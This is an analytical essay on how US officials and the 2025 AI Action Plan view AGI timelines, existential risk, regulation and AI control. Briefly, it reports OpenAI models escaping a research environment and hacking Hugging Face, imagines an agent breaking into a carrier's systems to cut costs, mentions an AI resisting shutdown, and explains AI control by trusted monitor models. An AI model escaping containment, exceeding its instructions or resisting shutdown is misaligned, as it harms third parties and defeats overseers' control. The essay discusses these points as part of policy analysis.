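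Whether he was right depends on what "imminent" means. If it means within six months or a year, he had a reasonable case in August 2025. But many forecasts had later dates. Goldman reports that Musk had said AGI might come in 2025 or 2026, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027. Schmidt's forecast of three to five years ran to 2030. A disappointing model in August 2025 could make all these forecasts less likely, but it could not disprove one whose date was still years away.

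Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI when he wrote this, and he rejected near-term AGI more clearly than Sacks did in his post. He was posting on social media, though, where people write loosely, and the word "effectively" slightly qualifies his claim.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By autumn 2025, Sacks had shifted his emphasis from whether the doomers were mistaken to who was paying them. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were acting out of self-interest or on behalf of billionaires. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

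Sacks's main corporate target was Anthropic, which he accused of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and so gets rid of start-ups and open models. Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris, but as a question for governments to ask about any incumbent rather than an accusation against one company.

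Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the laws it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Such exemptions weaken the charge as it applies to start-ups, though a start-up that reached the frontier would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival.

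In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation, writing that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by more than $1 billion, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good possible and took an early interest in the risk of rogue AI. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation.

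As evidence that the money had changed minds, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap alone doesn't show that the money was the cause, because Americans and Chinese people also differ in how much they trust their governments and companies, what their media may print, and how much they have benefited from recent economic growth. Supporting Sacks's explanation would require evidence, for instance, that opinion soured most among people the campaigns had reached.

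Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the campaign has done a poor job of spreading its message. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and believed that AI had enormous potential.

The complaint about money has some merit. If a handful of people fund most of the organisations that warn about AI, the reports from those organisations are not all independent opinions. That is a reason to read the reports more sceptically, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. The same scepticism would apply to forecasts from people who have invested in AI companies, whichever side they take.

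### "A better web search"

On 16 December 2025 the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked Sacks whether he had ever felt like Oppenheimer. Sacks replied that he was "not that worried" that AI would be catastrophic and that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched" (Hewitt, 2025, interview transcript, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*). He said AI is "quite different" from nuclear weapons because the best models are consumer products and every consumer will have a powerful one on their phone. He accepted that armies could use AI too.

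Hewitt then brought up Skynet. Sacks laughed and said it was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". Chatbots are good at giving answers, he said, "but it's really like a better web search". He said that AI "doesn't have a mind of its own" and "can't provide its own objective", and that he saw no evidence to the contrary. This repeated the fifth step of the August post in simpler words.

Kahn reports that seven months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sacks could still say that people had given the models their task. But the models pursued it in a way their developers had not intended and would have forbidden, which a better web search does not do. The incident is some evidence that an AI can be dangerous without inventing its own objective, if it can choose how to pursue the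 one it is given.

Hewitt also asked whether the first country to make a breakthrough would gain an exponentially growing advantage. "Well, that's possible," Sacks said, but his main reason for not wanting to fall behind was that "once you do, it's hard to catch up". This seems to conflict with his argument in August, when he cited how easily companies caught up with one another as evidence against a runaway leader. He may have had a different kind of lead in mind, since he went on to discuss app stores and developers who get used to one country's technology. He did not say how he would tell if an exponential advantage had begun.

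He was firmer about jobs. Asked whether AI would wipe out millions of them, he said "No", and cited a study from Yale's Budget Lab that found no discernible disruption to the labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. He added that building data centres had raised some construction workers' wages by 30%. The Yale study is decent evidence about how the models of 2022 to 2025 affected jobs. The higher wages are a benefit of the boom in AI investment, and don't indicate how AI will affect accountants or programmers once the data centres are finished.

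In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he returned to the survey figures and said he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). His immediate concern was regulation, and he said the country could lose the AI race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states". He called doomer thinking a "self-inflicted injury".

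### Sacks after Mythos

Sacks changed how he spoke about AI's abilities because of Mythos, the model that alarmed Vance in April 2026. In May he talked about hardening computer systems, which means finding and fixing their flaws before an attacker can use them. On 8 June, after leaving his post as czar, he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*), whereas six months earlier he had compared AI to a web search.

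In the same interview, Sacks said that AI had become "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" that people used to justify government intervention with "very little evidence to support it". He called the mood "almost like a moral panic". Six days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. Sacks had played a part in delaying the order. He warned against going on to create "an FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

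These two positions are compatible, since a person can want companies to patch their software without wanting a regulator to approve each model. Sacks treated Mythos as a specific problem with a specific remedy, and said he was "open to evidence" of other problems.

That week Sacks also returned to his earlier fear of a union of state and company. Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take equity in leading AI companies, and Trump, for whom Sacks had recently worked, had hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks used that phrase for the Sanders proposal and warned against nationalisation.

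In August 2026, Sacks responded to Amodei's defence of regulation. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and those who agreed with him thought it "too powerful to centralize". He called a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait in line for testing and that China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replied that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers, and that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

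When Sacks said "too powerful", he still saw the danger as coming from whoever holds the AI, so the phrase is not a sign that he had come round to the doomers' view. He had already called AI "very powerful" in December, in the same interview as the remark about web search, and his worry about centralised control dates from the August 2025 post.

Later that month he extended the objection to voluntary schemes. He called a proposed body to set safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks expected such standards to eventually become compulsory and to disadvantage open models.

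By September the leaders of some AI companies were talking about slowing down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked why they needed the government's permission. That is a good question for a company that says its own product is dangerous, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, and the "vigorous" competition that Sacks had praised a year earlier makes that loss larger. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, published on 14 September, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." In early October Bill Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people, and Sacks challenged him over whether regulation could work, according to *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (Terzo, 2026).

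Sacks has therefore revised his account of what current models can do, at least in hacking, but he did not revise his view of AGI in any of these remarks. He did not retract the August 2025 post, predict when AGI would arrive, or say what evidence would persuade him that it was close, although he had written that the situation could change.

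## Michael Kratsios: AI as a tool, infrastructure and export

While Sacks and Krishnan argued in public about how close AGI was, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, mostly did not address the question. He talks about AI as something that people use, companies build and the United States sells, and he sees the government's job as making this easier. In seven speeches, interviews and hearings between April 2025 and May 2026, he did not use the term AGI. When a member of Congress asked him directly about superintelligence, he replied that the government should fund research on the subject but not regulate "hypothetical harms".

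Between Trump's two terms, Kratsios was managing director of Scale AI, a start-up that prepares data for training AI models. After his nomination hearing, he wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that he supported standards and testing for the most advanced models as long as these measures avoided "excessive regulatory burdens".

### The Endless Frontiers speech

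In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), delivered to technologists in Austin, Texas, on 14 April, Kratsios called technologies "the tools with which we will make the destiny of our country manifest". His main theme was stagnation. He said that large language models "astonish us", but that recent progress "pales in comparison to the huge leaps of the 20th century". He said that passenger planes were slower than they used to be, that the power grid was precarious, and that the country had built only three commercial nuclear reactors in 30 years.

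Someone who expected AI to do most intellectual work within a few years would probably not have described 2025 this way. But Kratsios was talking about the past, and mostly about machines and energy. He later said the slowdown was in "the world of atoms", which is consistent with rapid progress in software.

He also said that there was "nothing predestined" about progress, and that it needed "the efforts and energies of men and women". He did not consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI would supply much of that effort. The dangers he named were bad regulation, debt, dependence on Chinese supplies and the theft of American research, none of which came from AI itself.

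### Risk as one item among many

On 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Kratsios discussed it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked whether AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he replied that the government had "a very important responsibility" to evaluate such risks and was well placed to do so because it employs weapons experts at its national laboratories.

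Kratsios described a test for biological risk in which a biologist who knows what would be dangerous questions the model and tries to get it to reveal something harmful. He doubted that this could become a worldwide standard, since so much depends on the individual expert. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, to develop better methods.

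But Kratsios said the country "cannot allow the evaluation of these risks to be the dominant driving force" of AI policy. He said Biden's officials had been "manically obsessed with existential risk". He said the new administration would also consider "this existential risk", as one point in a 30-page plan that covered 90 other things.

Existential risk usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, including people losing control of a very capable AI. Kratsios used the phrase for weapons that people might build with AI's help. That fits his view of AI as a tool, since the danger would come from someone using it, such as a terrorist, rather than from the AI acting against people on its own. Allen did not ask him about loss of control or AGI.

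Kratsios also attacked the reporting threshold in Biden's order, which required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. He said the number had been "pulled out of thin air by some think tank" and that more than 33 models had already passed it. If his count was right, the threshold had become a poor way to identify unusually powerful models. A level of computing that officials thought exceptional in October 2023 would also have become common within 21 months, which is hard to reconcile with a slow pace of change.

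He wanted agencies to regulate AI according to its use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle AI that diagnoses disease and the aviation regulator would handle drones, just as the car safety regulator learned about electronics when carmakers began to install them. One advantage is that people who have spent years reviewing medical devices already know what a missed diagnosis does to a patient, which a general AI regulator would have to learn.

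None of these agencies, though, has an obvious reason to examine a laboratory that is using its best model to design the next one, because the laboratory isn't selling a diagnostic or flying a drone. Recursive self-improvement could be well under way before a regulator saw a product. This gap matters a great deal to anyone who expects a rapid takeoff, but little if AI is a tool that does harm only when somebody misuses it.

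The problems Kratsios considered urgent were more practical. Asked how he would know whether the country was building fast enough, he said he would track the time from a developer's first permit application to "shovels in the ground". The head of a company helping to build Stargate, a huge data centre project in Texas, had told him the biggest problem was finding electricians. The company was flying them in from more than 40 states.

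### "So-called existential risk"

Kratsios took a harder line at the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, told the same meeting that AI could surpass human abilities in most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. That is close to a forecast of AGI between 2030 and 2035. Bengio added that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions.

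Kratsios thanked Bengio for the briefing but did not respond to the forecast. According to the United Nations transcript, he described AI as "an extension of human ingenuity and capacities". He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. He said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

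In July he had called the evaluation of catastrophic risks important but secondary, but now he called concern about existential risk a danger in itself. He did name some risks to the council, each coming from governments or other people. He said that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering", and that overregulation made it more likely that people would use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

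CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* takes the speech as a sign that the administration is sceptical of existential risks from AI. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show what Kratsios thinks about the timing of AGI. He could expect AGI by 2030 and still believe it will be a safe and very useful tool.

He came closer to the subject on 18 October, in an interview for a conference in Berkeley, California. Statecraft (2025), the newsletter interviewing him, told him that the people running the venue were more worried than he was about where AI was heading, and asked what he would say to them. Kratsios replied that the United States was in a race with others whose values were very different. He said Americans could not assume that they could "fully control what happens here" and that the rest of the world would "play along". Like Vance's answer to Douthat about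 a pause, his reply does not address whether the worried people are right about the technology.

Kratsios also said he did not want to wake up "in 20 years", with his child about to leave for college, and wish he had done more to keep the country ahead. The 20-year horizon is only weak evidence that he did not expect AGI by 2030, because he was a new parent using a figure of speech. He did have high expectations for AI, which he called "probably the greatest unlock for science in the history of the world".

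### The question about superintelligence

On 14 January 2026 Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee. In his prepared statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), he said the administration was approaching AI with "responsible boldness" and without fear. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, then asked him how he saw the risk of recursive self-improvement and what plan he had for it, citing growing concerns about "super intelligent systems". Whitesides was using that phrase in its specialist sense, since Trump did not order agencies to rename AI until 29 September, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

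Kratsios's answer is his most direct statement on the subject. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), he said, "I think we should be funding researchers who are working on those issues". But he thought that "attempting to regulate hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" would hurt the AI economy and could do more harm than good.

Kratsios did not deny that AI might one day improve itself, and did not say when. He accepted that the subject deserved public money, though he named no sum or programme. He opposed introducing regulation before anyone had demonstrated the harm.

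That rule is sensible for most products. If a new pacemaker is faulty, doctors report the first injuries, the regulator tightens its requirements and later patients are safer. The rule works badly if the first clear evidence comes shortly before the worst harm. In a rapid takeoff the gap might be only a few months, and Congress seldom passes a major law that quickly. Four months after the hearing, Kratsios hoped only that Congress would pass a general AI law by the end of the year, and he admitted that it would be difficult.

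He could reply that officials who regulate before they understand a danger tend to write rules like Biden's threshold. The disagreement therefore depends a lot on how fast a takeoff would be. If it took ten years, there would be time to do the research before writing the rules.

At the end of the hearing, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, returned to superintelligence and warned that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow". He then asked about federal and state legislation, and Kratsios answered only that question.

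Earlier, Kratsios had complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He expected most businesses to use smaller models, fine-tuned on their own data, and wanted NIST to help a bank or hospital test the one it planned to use. That makes sense if the aim is to get AI into ordinary use safely. But the first AI able to take over AI research will almost certainly be a frontier model, so someone worried about that would want the government to examine frontier models most closely.

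On jobs, he told the committee that AI was "empowering for an American worker", who could do the same job "better, safer, faster, more effectively". Unlike Vance in Paris, he did not say that AI would never replace anyone, and he mentioned retraining for "replaced workers". He also said that "the agentic future that we're going to be having" would obviously affect how people worked. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

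Kratsios was most enthusiastic about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science. He hoped it would shorten research that once took years to months, weeks or even days. The goal was to double the output of American research and development in a decade, which he said would be "the most transformational leap in scientific innovation that the world has ever seen". By July, more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

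Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. That would be a remarkable achievement for a country's scientists, but it is far slower than the growth expected by people who predict a rapid takeoff. A cautious official might set a target he could defend to Congress rather than one that matches his forecast, but this target does not depend on AGI arriving by 2036.

### Selling the American stack

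An AI stack is everything a country needs to use AI. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* quotes Kratsios saying in July 2025 that the United States had the best clouds, chips, models and applications, "and all those together create the AI stack". In the January hearing, he began the stack with critical minerals, which manufacturers use to make chips. The chips go into data centres, where developers train models, and other companies build applications on those models.

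A health ministry that wants an AI system to answer patients' questions and manage their records needs a data centre with chips, cloud software, a model that works in the local language and an application that nurses can use. Kratsios told CSIS that the chief technology officer of a large American company can compare suppliers for each of these layers and make them compete, but a technology minister abroad may have little experience of this. He wanted American companies to offer all the layers as a package, with loans from federal agencies.

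The idea came from his failures in Trump's first term, when he travelled the world trying to persuade governments not to buy telephone networks from the Chinese company Huawei. He told Statecraft he had learned that the best technology does not always win, because buyers care about price. This time, he said, the United States led at every layer and China could not make enough chips to export many. He thought this advantage might last for "the next year or two".

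He told the House that only the United States, China "and maybe a couple others" could train frontier models. Other countries, he said, mainly needed enough computing power to run existing models in hospitals, government offices and consumer services.

Kratsios made this offer in person in New Delhi in February 2026. "The future is something to be built, not awaited," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He warned that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies and cut poorer countries off from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear even though it could have brought abundance.

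In January he had called electricity the growing bottleneck for data centres. In New Delhi he said adoption was "the critical bottleneck" in getting economic value from AI. He said Americans would not use AI they did not trust, companies held back when they could not tell what the rules would be, and developing countries also lacked money and technical skills. He therefore announced new financing programmes and a "Tech Prosperity Corps", a branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers to help governments use AI.

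He promised that buyers would keep control of their data and infrastructure. American companies "build it; it's yours", he said, and the United States was not trying to lock customers in. In May, however, he said he wanted developing countries to be "actually reliant on the American tech stack". A country can own its data centre and still depend on American companies for replacement chips and new models, so it would have less control than "yours" suggests. The promise also assumes that the AI, like an ordinary tool, will do what its owner wants, which Bengio had told the Security Council nobody could yet guarantee.

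### After Mythos

In May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the CNBC journalist Julia Boorstin interviewed Kratsios at a Milken Institute event (*A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*). She asked how the government should prepare for models like Mythos. He called it an opportunity to find and patch weaknesses before enemies could exploit them, and to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world".

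He also said that later models might be "really good" at things related to biological or nuclear threats, and that the government had to be able to test for such abilities. In January he had complained that frontier models got too much attention, but now he was asking for the government to be better equipped to examine them. He had said something similar at CSIS the previous summer, so Mythos may have changed his priorities more than his beliefs. The threats he listed were still ones that people might carry out with a model.

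Boorstin asked whether AI would cause enough layoffs to affect the unemployment figures. "I'm not a labor economist," Kratsios said, but he was optimistic because the economy had recovered from earlier disruptions, including the Industrial Revolution, and people had found work in industries that nobody had imagined. AGI would be a harder test of this argument than those disruptions were, as it would be of Vance's argument about bank tellers.

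He used similar language in June, when he said at a White House ceremony for students that AI was "a magical technology" that people needed to demystify. IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026) also quotes him on preparing young people with "the most advanced tools available to them".

### Permits, forecasts and agents

The best argument for Kratsios's approach is that officials can do something about power plants and permits. Suppose one adviser expects AGI in 2028, another in 2045 and a third never. Officials can't settle that dispute, but they can exempt some data centres from lengthy environmental reviews or let companies build on federal land, as the Energy Department had already offered to do at four sites. The extra electricity will be useful whichever adviser is right, but strict rules written for AGI in 2028 could do a lot of damage if it arrives in 2045.

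There are limits to this. Kratsios acknowledged that most of the remaining obstacles to building were at state and local level, where he had little power. He told the Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. That spending also depends on a forecast, since it makes sense only if demand for AI keeps growing very quickly. And governments often prepare for events that may not happen, for example by stockpiling medicines for a pandemic. The research on recursive self-improvement that Kratsios told Whitesides he would support is one way to prepare for such an event.

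Another objection is that "tool" no longer describes the technology well. By 2026 companies were giving AI agents software tasks and leaving them to work unsupervised for hours. Unlike a hammer, an agent chooses its own steps, and its owner may never see most of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face through steps they chose themselves.

Sacks replied that AI still gets its objective from people. Kratsios has not answered the objection directly, but he has treated agents as another product that needs good standards. In the January hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked for common rules for how agents deal with one another, including a way to trace each agent to the person who authorised it. Kratsios said that his team had just been discussing this, and he announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in New Delhi. When other members raised the misuse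 of chatbots, he said that such misuse called for "accountability for harmful or inappropriate use" rather than blanket restrictions.

On this view an agent is still a tool, and whoever sends it out is responsible for what it does. That works well for fraud, where the person behind the agent wants the harm and the police need to find him, but less well when nobody wanted the harm. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its shipping costs, and the agent, without being asked to, breaks into a carrier's computers and changes the prices. With a good identity standard, the carrier would know whom to sue, but the standard wouldn't have stopped the break-in. To prevent such cases, somebody has to find out before release how often an agent goes beyond its instructions, and for the most capable agents that means testing frontier models.

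## What the AI Action Plan says and leaves out about AGI

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, signed by Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The 23-page plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Dean Ball, who worked on it in Kratsios's office, said eleven months later that he had written it partly for officials who would one day take AGI more seriously. White House officials have since accused him of exaggerating his role.

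### Three pillars and a word count

The first pillar, innovation, is about cutting regulation, encouraging open models and getting businesses, scientists and the armed forces to use AI. The second covers data centres, electricity, chip factories and the workers who build them. The third covers exports, export controls and the security risks of frontier models. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, most of which name a lead agency.

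The table shows how many times certain words occur in the headings and main text, excluding the contents page, the footnotes and an opening quotation from Trump.

| Word | Uses | Context |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, superintelligence | 0 | |
| Existential, catastrophe, catastrophic | 0 | |
| Frontier | 12 | Ten about AI models, developers or projects; one about research; one about energy |
| Autonomous | 2 | Drones; a Pentagon proving ground for autonomous systems |
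| Control (of AI) | 4 | All in the passage on interpretability and control |
| Control (of trade) | Nearly 20 | Mostly export controls on chips and the machines that make them |
| Safety | 1 | "Safety-critical" uses of AI |
| Adoption | About 20 | Use of AI by companies, agencies, the armed forces and allies |

The AI Action Plan uses the word "frontier" about AI ten times, and it is the plan's most relevant word to AGI. But three of those uses concern political bias or censorship, and one concerns giving federal employees access to language models. The other six concern foreign projects, how poorly people understand the models, and security testing.

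The introduction comes closer to discussing AGI when it promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". In the opening quotation, Trump calls AI a transformative technology and says that breakthroughs in such fields could "reshape the global balance of power". Both passages describe roughly what "transformative AI" means, but neither gives a date.

People close to the drafting knew the term AGI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, used it in a paper on developing the plan. The paper describes AI as rapidly approaching the ability to match or surpass experts in any domain. It also cites forecasts that a weaker form of AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, could emerge as early as 2026. Kratsios is a former member of the think tank's board, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate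 influence on government. Ball returned to the think tank when he left the White House. The drafters probably left AGI out deliberately, perhaps because they doubted it or because they thought the word would put readers off.

### Passages that suit a future with very capable AI

Several passages in the plan make good sense if very capable AI is near. In one, the White House acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on three problems, including interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) and robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone feeds it misleading inputs).

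The third problem is control. Since about 2023, safety researchers have used "AI control" to mean methods that prevent harm even if a model is trying to get around its overseers. For example, a company might use a weaker model it trusts to check code written by a stronger one before anyone runs it. A reader who knew this usage would see a programme for handling AI that might work against its makers, but an official who didn't might think of the system that steers a drone. The plan's stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

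The AI Action Plan is more explicit about timing in its passage on testing, which warns that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, lead the testing of frontier models in partnership with their developers. Its stated reason is that America leads in AI, so dangers found in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Less than nine months after the plan was published, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities were the kind of risk the passage describes.

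The plan's biosecurity measures are meant to stop AI from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers. The plan would require every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that check the ordered sequence and verify the customer. It also calls for a way to enforce this requirement, instead of relying on suppliers to say they comply, and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers so that someone turned away by one company can't simply order from another.

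The White House also wanted military and intelligence data centres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It cited the "vastly expanded capabilities" AI might have in future, but its main concern was protecting the secret data that agencies would feed into the models. It separately recommended that agencies help AI companies guard their innovations against hackers and insiders.

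The plan aims to limit disruption to essential services and ensure a fast response if AI systems fail. It calls for agencies to add AI to their existing playbooks for computer emergencies and to develop "fly-away kits" for response teams. These are sensible preparations for failures such as a hospital's diagnostic system breaking down. They would help much less with an AI that resisted attempts to shut it off, a scenario the plan doesn't discuss.

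Two other recommendations are easy to miss because of where they appear. The first, at the end of a list about encouraging American industry to adopt AI, is for intelligence agencies to collect information on "foreign frontier AI projects". The second concerns the Pentagon's access to computing "in the event of a national emergency". The Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies and others to get priority during a major conflict. This recommendation appears between one on automating office and military workflows and one on teaching AI at military colleges.

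### AI as an ordinary industry

Most of the plan is about more familiar problems. The White House compares AI to "most general-purpose technologies of the past", which also needed new infrastructure. It says the main obstacle to getting more out of AI is slow adoption in large organisations, not a shortage of capable models. It proposes a "try-first" culture, with places where companies can test AI tools supervised by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration.

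Start-ups and universities often cannot afford the long contracts that cloud companies demand for computing power, so the plan proposes spot and forward markets like those for other commodities. A university could then buy a month of computing at the going price, or fix a price now for computing it will need next spring.

In its section on science, the AI Action Plan assumes that physical work will limit how much AI can speed up research. It says AI will help form hypotheses and design experiments, but that AI's predictions will be "of little use" unless scientists can also run more experiments. It therefore recommends automated laboratories. The plan does not consider AI research itself, where many experiments need only computers, and so leaves out recursive self-improvement.

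The AI Action Plan says in its introduction that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". But its later recommendations allow for job losses, with money for retraining people who lose jobs to AI and a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

### Ball's second audience

Ball explained his approach in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He had expected models with frightening hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but he said Washington "wasn't living in that world" when he was writing. So he wrote both for the officials of 2025 and for the same people in the near future, once they were "30% more AGI pilled", and later 50%. "AGI-pilled" is slang for being persuaded that AGI is near and will matter enormously. He hoped these officials would then reread the plan "in a totally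 different way".

Ball's example was the recommendation on emergency computing. He described it as an oblique reference to the military "commandeering all the data centers in the country" in a crisis and linking them for a purpose he did not specify. He said it sounded like an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 essays that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the government would end up running the project to build it. Ball thought the language was mundane enough that few people had noticed.

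He also wished he had been more explicit that the plan was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff". The published text doesn't mention AI agents. He thought the plan read more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy, and said he would have spent another two months on that if he could. There had also been no time for detailed studies of particular sectors, such as how hospitals keep records or how the Department of Veterans Affairs might try out AI in its own clinics.

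He said the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance, even though he had worked on the subject both before and after his time in government. Few people in the administration were then willing to discuss it, and he thought most of it was a matter for Congress, whereas the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. He now thought the plan should have included a warning to officials that AI would become scary at some point, and advice on how not to panic.

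### The dispute over who wrote it

This account is weaker evidence of the administration's views if Ball had little influence. In August 2026 three unnamed White House officials told the *New York Post* that he had exaggerated his role in the plan. According to a summary of the report by SmarterX, an AI education company, they described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas the White House regularly ignored. One called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". The day before, according to Gazetteer SF, *Business Insider* had quoted an official who said that he was "no longer trusted by the administration".

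These officials had reasons to belittle Ball. In February 2026 he called the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "a psychotic power grab". In a June essay he wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience with frontier AI. In July he argued with officials over Chinese models. Emil Michael of the Pentagon called him the AI world's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture. Ball has an interest too, since being known as the plan's author makes him more valuable to OpenAI.

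Evidence from before the quarrel is more useful. Ball left the White House in August 2025 on good enough terms to thank Kratsios and Sacks, and MeriTalk reported then that he had "played a large role" in developing the plan. A month later, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* introduced him as the plan's "organizing author". Both descriptions may have come partly from Ball himself, but no official seems to have objected to them at the time. He told Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, that he had used AI to list the legal powers available to him, but had not asked it to write the plan.

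Ball therefore probably drafted much of the text, but he may not have decided the policy. He started in mid-April, almost halfway through the 180 days Trump had allowed for the plan, and Axios described Sacks and Krishnan, not Ball, as key architects of the wider AI agenda. Ball's superiors may have chosen the plan's aims and cut what they disliked, even if he wrote most of it. In that case, both his account of the drafting and the officials' complaint that they often ignored his ideas could be largely true.

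### A hidden message or standard clauses?

The strongest evidence that the plan was also written for a second audience is its wording on control and the fact that the recommendations about foreign projects and emergency computing appear under headings about adoption. A drafter who wanted officials to approve preparations for AGI without an argument about AGI might well have put them there. Ball himself gives the recommendation on emergency computing as an example, so he presumably remembers what he meant by it.

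But his description goes well beyond the text, which refers to agreements that companies would sign in advance and doesn't mention seizing data centres, using all of them or joining them together. The Pentagon already has similar arrangements with other industries. Since the 1950s, American airlines have pledged aircraft to a reserve fleet that the military can use in an emergency. A general who thought AI would never get much better than it was in 2025 could still want priority access to cloud computing during a war, to handle intelligence reports and move supplies.

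The recommendations in the other passages would also be more valuable if AGI came soon, but none depends on it. Governments screen for dangerous pathogens because people can misuse biology even without AI, and DARPA began a programme on explaining AI decisions in 2017, long before most officials had heard of AGI.

The plan leaves out some measures that depend on AGI. It does not recommend what to do if AI begins to take over a company's research, address models that companies use internally but have not released, or suggest how officials would recognise AGI. Ball's explanation that governance was mainly for Congress accounts for only some of these omissions. For instance, agencies did not need a new law to ask companies for voluntary reports on how much of their research AI was doing.

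The plan's signers didn't present it as preparation for AGI either. In the White House's launch statement (2025), Rubio stressed that America must remain the dominant force in AI, while Sacks mentioned workers and the need to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Seventeen days later, Sacks argued on X that AGI was overhyped.

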